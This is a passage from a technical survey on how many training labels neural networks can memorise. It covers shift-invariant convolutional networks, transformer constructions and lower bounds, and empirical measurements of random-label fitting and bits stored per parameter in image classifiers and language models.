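The condition on patches also tends to exclude shifted copies of a training image, because a copy shares most of its patches with the original. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) studies networks whose output stays the same when the image moves horizontally or vertically, with pixels that leave at one edge returning at the opposite edge. An image and its shifted copies must then have the same label, so N should count them only once. The results also cover reflections, rotations and any other finite group of transformations that preserve lengths and angles.

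The relevant distance between two images is the smallest distance from one to any shifted copy of the other. For example, the ordinary distance between the three-pixel images (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) is √3, but shifting the second gives (1, 1, 0), which is only 1 away from the first. The networks can tell apart any two images with a positive relevant distance, meaning any two that are not shifted copies of each other.

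The construction uses two convolutional layers of threshold neurons, with filters as large as the image. The first layer has T random filters. To build a filter for the second layer, the algorithm picks an image x labelled +1 and finds the first-layer neurons that are off for x. It then counts how many of them switch on for each image. The count is zero for x, small for images close to x, and larger for images labelled −1. The new neuron fires if the count is below the smallest count for any image labelled −1. It makes this comparison at every shift, and global max pooling then keeps only the largest result, so the network outputs +1 if any shift matches.

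One second-layer filter can therefore handle a whole group of similar images. A group may extend almost as far as the nearest group centre of the other class, up to a logarithmic factor. If M groups cover the images labelled +1, the network has on the order of

(M + c)pT

parameters, where p is the number of pixels and c the number of colour channels. For images in the unit ball, T must be of order 1/δ times a logarithm, plus a term for the spread of the groups. Here δ is the smallest distance, allowing for shifts, between group centres of opposite classes.

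N does not appear in this bound. If each class forms one compact cluster, a single second-layer filter is enough, however many images there are. But with arbitrary labels, neighbouring images can have different labels, and every image labelled +1 may need its own group. The bound is then of order Np/δ, times a logarithm. This is well above Nguyen and Hein's roughly 2N parameters, although their network is not shift-invariant and their proof requires a continuous activation function. Dirksen and colleagues prove no lower bound, so the difference may come from the construction rather than the invariance.

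Even true labels can come close to the worst case. On CIFAR-10, once Dirksen and colleagues' network had fitted about 40% of the images, each further image took roughly one more filter. On MNIST, this began only at about 90%. Ignoring shifts helped when the data contained shifted copies. When every image appeared in four positions, a comparable fully connected network needed about four times as many second-layer neurons as their network needed filters.

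### One label per sequence or one per token

A transformer takes a sequence of n tokens, such as words, each given as a list of d numbers. Its self-attention layers update each token's list by adding a weighted average of linearly transformed lists from all the tokens. The weights come from inner products between the tokens, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that sum to 1. Between these layers, a feed-forward ReLU network processes each token separately, using the same parameters for every token.

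Memorisation can mean fitting one label for each of N sequences, such as the next word, or one label for every token, which makes nN labels for sequences of length n. *Provable Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kim, Kim and Mozafari, 2023) gives constructions for both. The constructions assume that any two different tokens in the data are at least δ apart. This is stronger than requiring whole sequences to be δ apart, but it suits language, where every token comes from a limited vocabulary.

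Their transformer first turns each token into a single number. On the order of n self-attention layers then combine these into one number for the whole sequence. The token's number and the sequence's number together identify the token in its context. The remaining task is the same as for a fully connected network, and the feed-forward layers look up the labels using Vardi and colleagues' bit-extraction method.

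The construction in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) needs only one self-attention layer, which averages over the tokens. Suppose the tokens a, b and c stand for 1, 10 and 100. The sequence a, a, b then sums to 12, and if each token occurs fewer than ten times, the digits of the sum show how often each one occurs. For sequences of a fixed length, the average contains the same information.

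With a large vocabulary, these numbers would be extremely long, but much shorter ones are enough because only N sums have to differ. At most N different tokens need a nonzero number. If we choose tokens one at a time and group sequences that contain each chosen token the same number of times, then any group containing sequences with different contents can be split by choosing another token, and N sequences can be split at most N − 1 times. A feed-forward network with about √N parameters can assign the numbers, and another of about the same size can turn the sums into labels.

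The table shows the number of parameters, without constants and logarithms.

| Labels | Kim and colleagues | Kajitsuka and Sato | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per sequence | d + n + √N | d + √N | √N |
| One per token | d + n + √(nN) | d + √(nN) | √(nN), for hard attention |

For a million sequences of 100 tokens, √N is 1,000 and √(nN) is 10,000. A fully connected network would also need a weight for each of its dn inputs, or 51,200 weights if d is 512. The transformer needs only 512, because it applies the same weights to every token.

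The feed-forward layers hold the labels in these constructions. In Kim and colleagues' network for one label per token, the feed-forward layers have on the order of √(nN) parameters, while the self-attention layers have only on the order of n. The networks are at most 16 neurons wide, and when N is much larger than n, almost all their depth serves to store and extract labels.

The lower bound for one label per sequence uses sequences that repeat a single token. Averaging identical vectors leaves them unchanged, so self-attention only applies a linear map. The transformer therefore behaves like a feed-forward network, and its VC dimension is at most of order P². For one label per token, Kajitsuka and Sato count sign patterns to prove a lower bound of about √(nN) parameters, but only for hard attention, where each token takes information only from the tokens with the highest inner products.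 It is still unknown whether fewer parameters would be enough with softmax attention.

As with shifted images, a transformer may be unable to tell some sequences apart. Self-attention over the whole sequence ignores token order, so in Kajitsuka and Sato's setting two sequences must have the same label if they contain the same tokens equally often and end in the same token. Position encodings, which mark each token's place, remove this restriction. Order also matters if each token can use only itself and earlier tokens, as is common in language models. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) prove in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* that, without position encodings, such a transformer can distinguish all sequences except those that repeat the same symbol a different number of times.

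### Precision and depth

The √N saving again relies on bit extraction, which requires weights with many digits. Kajitsuka and Sato's network for one label per sequence has about √N parameters of about √N bits each, or about N bits in total. At a fixed precision, the number of parameters must again grow in proportion to N. Yu and colleagues prove that, for short sequences and a fixed set of symbols, this growth rate is also sufficient, up to logarithmic factors.

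Letting the transformer write out intermediate steps before it answers, known as chain of thought, does not change this order. The steps depend on the same parameters, so they do not increase the number of possible parameter settings. Sequence length is a separate limit at fixed precision. Yu and colleagues find that, for any given size of transformer, there is a set of at most ten sequences, built from at most five symbols, that it cannot memorise because they are too long.

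Depth is necessary too, at least with hard attention. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, consider transformers with L blocks, each made of a self-attention layer and a feed-forward network of limited depth. They prove that the VC dimension is at most of order PL log(nP). One binary label per sequence therefore requires

PL log(nP) ≳ N,

much as for fully connected ReLU networks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a transformer with 100 blocks needs 10,000 parameters to memorise a million sequences. If the number of blocks is fixed, the number of parameters must grow almost in proportion to N. Kim and colleagues observed roughly linear growth when they trained transformers with six blocks on real data.

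The sequence length n appears only inside the logarithm. The signs of the differences between scores determine which tokens have the highest scores, and these differences are piecewise polynomial in the parameters. Longer sequences add polynomials but no variables.

Yang and colleagues also construct transformers with a VC dimension of at least order PL log(nP/L), so the factor log n is not an artefact of the proof. The input to these transformers contains a table of possible answers. For example, ten points have 1,024 binary labellings, and 1,024 positions in the sequence can list them all, so one lookup supplies ten labels. A single parameter stores the addresses for L lookups as successive digits, and each block reads one address and shifts the rest forward. This is another form of bit extraction and again relies on favourable inputs.

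Much less is known about softmax attention. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* that the VC dimension of any fixed architecture is at most of order n⁴, and they construct transformers for which it is at least of order n. The constants depend on the architecture, so the theorem does not show how many parameters or layers N labels require. But it does limit bit extraction, since it implies that no fixed transformer can output the k-th binary digit of a number in its input if k grows faster than n⁴, even with unlimited precision.

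### Shallow transformers

A single block can memorise any suitably separated data if it has enough parameters. In an earlier paper (2023), Kajitsuka and Sato showed that one softmax self-attention layer with a single head (one set of attention weights) can fit a label for every token. This takes of order dnN + d² parameters. For a million sequences of 100 tokens with d = 512, that is about 51 billion, compared with about 10,000 for the deep construction, again ignoring constants and logarithms. One layer of hard attention is not enough for this task.

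Self-attention layers can also memorise labels on their own. Mahdavi and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, prove that one layer with H heads and on the order of Hd² parameters can memorise at least on the order of Hn examples, or about d²/n parameters per example. The theorem requires n < d and certain independence conditions on the inputs. Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, extend exact memorisation by a self-attention layer to sequences of any length.

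Predicting the next word in real text can require far more than one label per sequence. The same context may occur many times with different continuations, so the network has to output a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, therefore count distinct contexts instead of documents. For N distinct contexts and a vocabulary of ω words, a one-layer transformer needs on the order of ωN parameters, and that order is also sufficient. This agrees with the earlier bound of one parameter per real-valued label. A million contexts and a vocabulary of 50,000 words would require on the order of 50 billion parameters.

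For a fixed number of class labels, no comparable lower bound is known for shallow softmax transformers. Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out a √N-type saving at constant depth, but only for hard attention. Their method does not extend to softmax because, with the exponential function, the outputs are no longer piecewise polynomial in the parameters.

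## How do the depth bounds compare with what trained networks fit?

In most experiments, the number of random labels that trained networks can fit grows roughly in proportion to their number of parameters. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the number of labels cannot keep growing faster than the number of parameters at any depth. Extra depth lets image classifiers fit more random labels with the same number of parameters, but it hardly changes how much language models store. None of the experiments shows the much faster growth with depth that bit extraction allows.

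### Random labels on CIFAR-10

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images a random label from the ten classes. They cropped the images to 28 × 28 pixels, so each input had 2,352 numbers, and trained several networks on them without weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) or other explicit regularisation.

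| Network | Parameters | Parameters per image | Random labels fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 33 | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 28 | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 35 | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 24 | 99.34% |

On new images, all of these networks did about as well as guessing.

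The networks are far larger than the general lower bounds require. A random labelling of 50,000 images with ten classes contains about 166,000 bits, so a network needs at least 5,191 32-bit weights to store it. The smallest network has 233 times that many. Even fitting real-valued labels exactly would require only 50,000 parameters.

Suitable weights were certain to exist for the network with three hidden layers, because Yun and colleagues proved that two hidden layers of 512 neurons can already fit any labels on any 65,536 distinct points. The network with one hidden layer has no such guarantee, since points on a line could require 49,998 neurons. But if the images are in general position, Bubeck and colleagues' construction with slabs needs only 88 neurons to output each image's class number c. The output layer can convert this into a classifier's ten outputs by computing 2kc − k² for each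 class k, which is largest when k = c. The trained network with one hidden layer had nearly six times as many neurons but got 330 images wrong, so if the images are in general position, suitable weights existed and training did not find them.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues could train networks on random labels without changing the learning-rate schedule, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The two fully connected networks had one and three hidden layers, so training can succeed with far fewer than the 97 layers that guarantee good conditioning for 10,000 points. When they replaced the images with random pixels, fitting began sooner than with random labels on real images. They suggest this is because random images lie further apart, which would agree with the effect of spacing on the kernel matrix.

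They also trained a larger network, Inception V3, on ImageNet's 1,281,167 images with random labels from 1,000 classes. It fitted 95.20% of them without any tuning for the new labels, and 87.81% with weight decay.

### Depth at equal size

Fitting every label gives only a lower bound on a network's capacity, so measuring the effect of depth requires networks near their limit. Park and colleagues trained five residual networks, which are convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds its result to its own input. Each had about 50,000 parameters, or about one per CIFAR-10 training image. They trained the networks for 500,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and averaged three runs. On both collections, the deeper and narrower networks reached higher training accuracy.

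The networks were trained on the true labels, so the deeper ones might have learned more of the patterns that images of a class share. This could explain the SVHN result, where accuracy on new images also rose with depth. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy on new images fell as training accuracy rose, which suggests that the deeper networks memorised more individual images.

Park and colleagues also varied the number of channels, which is the width of such a network, from five to 30, and the number of residual blocks from five to 50. Networks with 15 channels reached a training accuracy of over 99%, while those with five did not fit the data. This does not contradict their theorem that three neurons per layer are enough, because the theorem concerns fully connected networks with a depth of order N^(2/3). That depth is about 1,400 for 50,000 points, while 50 blocks have only about 100 layers.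 The theorem also does not cover whether gradient descent finds the weights, and Park and colleagues give this as the reason their experiments differ from the theorem.

### Measuring the largest training set a network can fit

*Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, by Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, also tests the role of depth with random labels. The study measures effective model complexity (EMC), the largest number of samples that a given network and training procedure fit perfectly. The researchers start with a small training set. If the network reaches 100% training accuracy, they reset its weights and train it on a larger, newly drawn set. If it fails, they try three more times with different random seeds. Requiring only 98% accuracy made no significant difference.

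A network might also fail because training stopped too early. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore check three things before they accept a failure:

- The gradient over all samples is smaller than a threshold, which they set separately for each type of network.
- The average loss has not fallen for ten consecutive passes through the data.
- The matrix of second derivatives of the loss has no eigenvalue below −0.01. A clearly negative eigenvalue would mean that the loss still curves downwards in some direction, so the network would be at a saddle point instead of a minimum.

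These checks make it likely that training has reached a minimum, but a better minimum may exist. EMC is therefore a lower limit on what the architecture can fit.

Most of the experiments used 20 million synthetic images in ten classes because ordinary image collections are too small. With random labels, both fully connected and convolutional networks fitted significantly fewer samples than they had parameters. The number of samples they fitted grew roughly linearly with the number of parameters.

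In most of these experiments, the researchers enlarged the networks by widening them. At a fixed depth, the sign-pattern bound allows little more than linear growth, so this linear growth is not evidence against bit extraction. Increasing the depth at a fixed width would be a better test, because bit extraction could then make the number of labels grow roughly quadratically.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared several ways of enlarging residual networks. Adding layers increased the EMC more per added parameter than widening the layers did. This also held for random labels, so the advantage of depth does not come only from learning regularities in the data. The theory also favours depth, but a larger gain per parameter is a much weaker effect than quadratic growth. The most efficient strategy they tested, the ResNet-RS scaling rule, increases both depth and width.

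Other results suggest that these networks were not close to the limit set by their precision. The researchers trained convolutional networks with 8-bit weights and four times as many parameters as the usual 32-bit networks, so both used the same memory. The 8-bit networks fitted about one random label for every four parameters, or one per 32 bits of memory. The 32-bit networks had fitted fewer labels in the same memory, so they must have left much of their extra precision unused.

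Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that random labels became harder to fit when they merged the 100 classes of a similar collection, CIFAR-100, into fewer classes. This was unexpected because a random label from 100 classes contains more information than one from ten, so it should be harder to store. They explain that with few classes the network must give many dissimilar images the same label, which conflicts with its tendency to group similar images. In these experiments, that difficulty mattered more than the number of bits.

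The study covers many factors with only a few settings for each, as its authors acknowledge, so the advantage of depth may not extend to other architectures. The evidence for depth is less favourable in transformers. In *Capacity Matters*, Changalidis and Härmä (2025) trained transformers on statements from a medical knowledge base and found that the width of the token representations mainly determined how much the models memorised. Adding layers helped little and could be a disadvantage on simpler data.

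Width alone can also make small networks more efficient. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports the smallest width at which a one-layer transformer memorises a whole set of facts, for 11 sets of between 45 and 49,920 facts. The width needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the number of parameters per fact, excluding parameters that represent tokens, kept falling. This trend has to end if the vocabulary is fixed, because the total number of weights grows only polynomially with width and each weight holds a fixed number of bits.

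### Bits per parameter in language models

Language models make it easier to measure information directly. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits. They measured memorisation as the number of bits a model saves in encoding the data. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/2,048 saves ten of the 11 bits. Since the tokens are random, there are no regularities to learn, so any saving must come from memorisation.

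As the data sets grew, the amount memorised rose to a plateau, which Morris and colleagues took as the model's capacity. They trained for a million steps and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table averages their results over four widths, from 32 to 256.

| Layers | Bits per parameter, 16-bit training | Bits per parameter, 32-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| 2 | 3.76 | 4.06 |
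| 4 | 3.45 | 3.84 |
| 8 | 3.30 | 3.68 |

The number of bits stored per parameter shows no upward trend with depth. In two models of similar size trained at 16-bit precision, the one-layer model (469,000 parameters) stored 3.61 bits per parameter and the eight-layer model (535,000 parameters) stored 3.19. With 32-bit training, the eight-layer model stored slightly more than the one-layer model, 3.83 bits compared with 3.65. Doubling the precision raised the average over all models by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

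Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a capacity of about two bits per parameter for facts written as ordinary sentences. They invented up to 20 million people with random birth dates, employers and other attributes, and counted only the information in the names and attributes. Each person's attributes account for about 47.6 bits.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, capacity per parameter was almost the same for models of one million to 500 million parameters, whatever their depth and width, though one-layer models stored slightly less. No model exceeded 2.3 bits per parameter. If a data set required at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned nearly all of it. With 100 exposures to each fact, capacity was about one bit per parameter.

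Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the feed-forward layers, which hold the labels in the theoretical constructions for transformers. The remaining attention layers still stored about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. With 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Trained transformers therefore do not need feed-forward layers to store information, unlike the constructions in the proofs.

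Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a lower capacity, about 0.785 bits per parameter. Their two-layer transformers learned one random label for each short sequence, whereas Morris and colleagues' transformers had to predict every token of a long one. Capacity therefore depends on the task and the training procedure, so differences between studies are weak evidence about architecture.

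Song and Ye also measured how long memorisation takes. If f is the fraction of the capacity that the data set would fill, their transformers fitted 99% of the labels after about

12.07 × e^(11.1f)

passes through the data. This is about 37 passes at a tenth of the capacity, 190 at a quarter and 3,100 at half. They fitted the formula to fractions between 0.02 and 0.51, so it does not show what happens close to the limit. Still, it gives a practical reason for making networks much larger than the minimum.

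### Using the same layers repeatedly

Adding layers to a network normally adds parameters. A looped transformer passes its representations through the same layers several times, which increases its effective depth without adding parameters, so any gain in capacity would have to come from depth.

In theory, looping could help with bit extraction, because the same step extracts every digit and can reuse one set of weights. The sign-pattern bound depends on the product of parameters and depth, so it would allow a network that runs its layers four times to store roughly four times as many labels. The bit count allows no increase if the network was already full, because looping doesn't give its weights any more possible settings.

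*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a direct test with invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. The models had between one million and 40 million parameters, and they stored about two bits per parameter whether they used their layers once or four times.

Looping did help the models combine what they had stored. In one task, they had to evaluate expressions in arithmetic modulo 23 without writing out intermediate steps. For expressions with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model answered 11.0% correctly with one pass through its layers and 92.2% with four. An ordinary 12-layer model reached 34.8%.

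Experiments with larger models show a similar difference between reasoning and knowledge. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped language model with an ordinary one that has 2.7 times as many parameters and uses the same amount of computation per answer. The looped model scores within about a point of the ordinary one on mathematics and reading comprehension, but it scores lower on tests of knowledge and common sense.

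Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, examined how much depth a model uses to retrieve a fact. They trained a model that runs a block of 11 layers eight times and, after each pass, trained a simple decoder to read facts about people from the model's internal representations. Reaching 95% of the final score took about 3.8 passes with 20,000 people, 5.5 with 50,000 and 6.7 with 100,000. The final score hardly changed.

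The delay came from the training method, not from larger memories needing more depth. Massoli and colleagues also trained models to give the answer after every pass, with a separate output layer for each pass. Nearly all the information was then readable after the first pass in all eight configurations they tested. Even the ordinary models they trained with 44 or 88 separate layers usually reached about the same final scores as the looped ones.

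### Which bounds the measurements fit

The results for language models are consistent with the precision bound, under which capacity is proportional to the number of parameters at any depth, but they stay well below its limit. The table shows how much of each weight's memory the networks used. The value for the image networks assumes that a random label from ten classes contains 3.3 bits.

| Measurement | Bits in each weight | Bits stored per weight | Share used |
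|---|---|---|---|
| *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* | 8 | 0.83 | 10% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, weights rounded after training | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, weights rounded after training | 4 | 0.7 | 18% |
| Morris and colleagues | 16 | 3.51 | 22% |
| Morris and colleagues | 32 | 3.83 | 12% |

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rounding 16-bit weights to eight bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to four bits reduced it by more than half. So training leaves much of the available precision unused.

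If trained networks matched the constructions that memorise N labels with about √N parameters, the number of labels they fit would grow roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the number of bits per parameter would keep rising. Morris and colleagues trained models with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters. Quadratic growth would raise bits per parameter about 85-fold over this range, but they found no systematic increase.

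Such growth is impossible with ordinary number formats anyway. To memorise a million labels with about N^(2/3) parameters, Park and colleagues' construction needs weights of roughly 10,000 bits each. With 16-bit weights, a network could store at most 4.6 times as much per weight as the average model of Morris and colleagues. Deeper networks could in principle make up part of that difference, but those trained in Morris and colleagues' experiments did not.

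The advantage of depth in image networks is compatible with both theories. Those networks fitted less than one ten-class label per 32-bit parameter, which is far below the precision limit. The measurements do not show whether the deeper networks extracted labels from the digits of their weights or were easier to train.

### What a random-label experiment can test

Lower bounds based on counting apply to random labels almost as strictly as to the hardest labels. By the bit count, the chance that a network can produce a random labelling is at most 2^(Pb)/Cᴺ. If the weights hold ten bits fewer than required, this chance is below one in a thousand, so one successful fit to random labels is good evidence that the network has enough bits.

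Bounds for the worst possible set of points do not limit what a network can do on a particular collection of photographs. For example, the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer fitted 99.34% of its random labels with about a hundredth of the neurons that points on a line could require. Testing a worst-case bound would mean training on the difficult points themselves.

A construction can be correct even if a trained network of that size fails to fit the labels, because training may not find the right weights. Fitting the labels with a network much larger than the lower bound also doesn't show that the bound is tight.

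Most networks in practice are of this larger kind. Dirksen and colleagues point out that theorists usually look for the smallest network that can fit the data, whereas modern practice uses far more parameters than necessary. In such networks, the training labels leave the function largely undetermined. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on new images.

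### Why real labels can need less

True labels usually follow patterns, so a network need not store each one separately. In experiments by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, convolutional networks could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, although they fitted fewer randomly labelled ones. Fully connected networks, which have no built-in preference for patterns that recur across an image, fitted less than one image per parameter even with the true labels. The more a network's EMC rose when true labels replaced random ones, the smaller the gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones.

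*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an exact calculation of how many samples a linear classifier can fit when a fraction ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a rule the classifier can represent. If all the labels are random, the limit is two samples per parameter. As ε approaches zero, the limit grows like ε^(−1/3), so reducing the random share a thousandfold allows about ten times as many samples. These limits apply when each output only needs the right sign. If the outputs must equal the labels exactly, the limit is one sample per parameter, whatever ε is.

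*Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2024) gives a guarantee like the one for shift-invariant networks, but for fully connected networks with two hidden layers. The number of parameters depends on the shapes and relative positions of the two classes, not on the number of samples.

This is consistent with the bit count, because with arbitrary labels the guaranteed size again grows with the data. The bits per parameter measured for random sequences therefore do not give the number of photographs or sentences a network can fit.

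### How depth and width move the interpolation threshold

The second fall of the double-descent curve begins around the interpolation threshold, where a network can barely fit its training data. One can cross this threshold by enlarging the network or changing the amount of data. Morris and colleagues kept the network fixed and added data, and the error on unseen data began its second fall when the information in the training set exceeded the model's capacity. They found this for random sequences and, in further experiments, for real text.

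Capacity was nearly proportional to the number of parameters, so width changed the threshold more than depth did. The figures below are the 16-bit measurements divided by the 704 bits in each random sequence.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Sequences at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 1.06 million | 5,300 |
| 8 | 128 | 1.86 million | 9,200 |
| 4 | 256 | 3.70 million | 18,500 |

Doubling the depth multiplied the threshold by 1.7 and doubling the width multiplied it by 3.5, almost exactly the factors by which the number of parameters grew.

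In image classifiers, depth should have a larger effect for the same number of parameters. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that adding layers raised the EMC more efficiently than widening them. Since the threshold is the point where the EMC equals the size of the training set, a deeper network should reach it with fewer parameters. Weight decay lowered the EMC in their experiments, so it should move the threshold towards larger networks.

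Depth does not move the threshold in this way if only the output layer learns. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) examines a network whose single hidden layer has fixed random weights. The training error reaches zero once there are as many trainable weights as samples, in line with the rank limit on the kernel matrix. More random layers would not lower this threshold, because they would add no trainable weights. The paper also identifies a second threshold, at about Nd parameters, beyond which the training inputs can be reconstructed from the weights.

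Depth and width can affect accuracy on new data differently from how they affect memorisation. In Park and colleagues' experiments, deeper networks fitted more training labels than shallower ones of the same size. But past the interpolation threshold, where the networks could fit all their training data, widening them improved accuracy on new images more than deepening them did.
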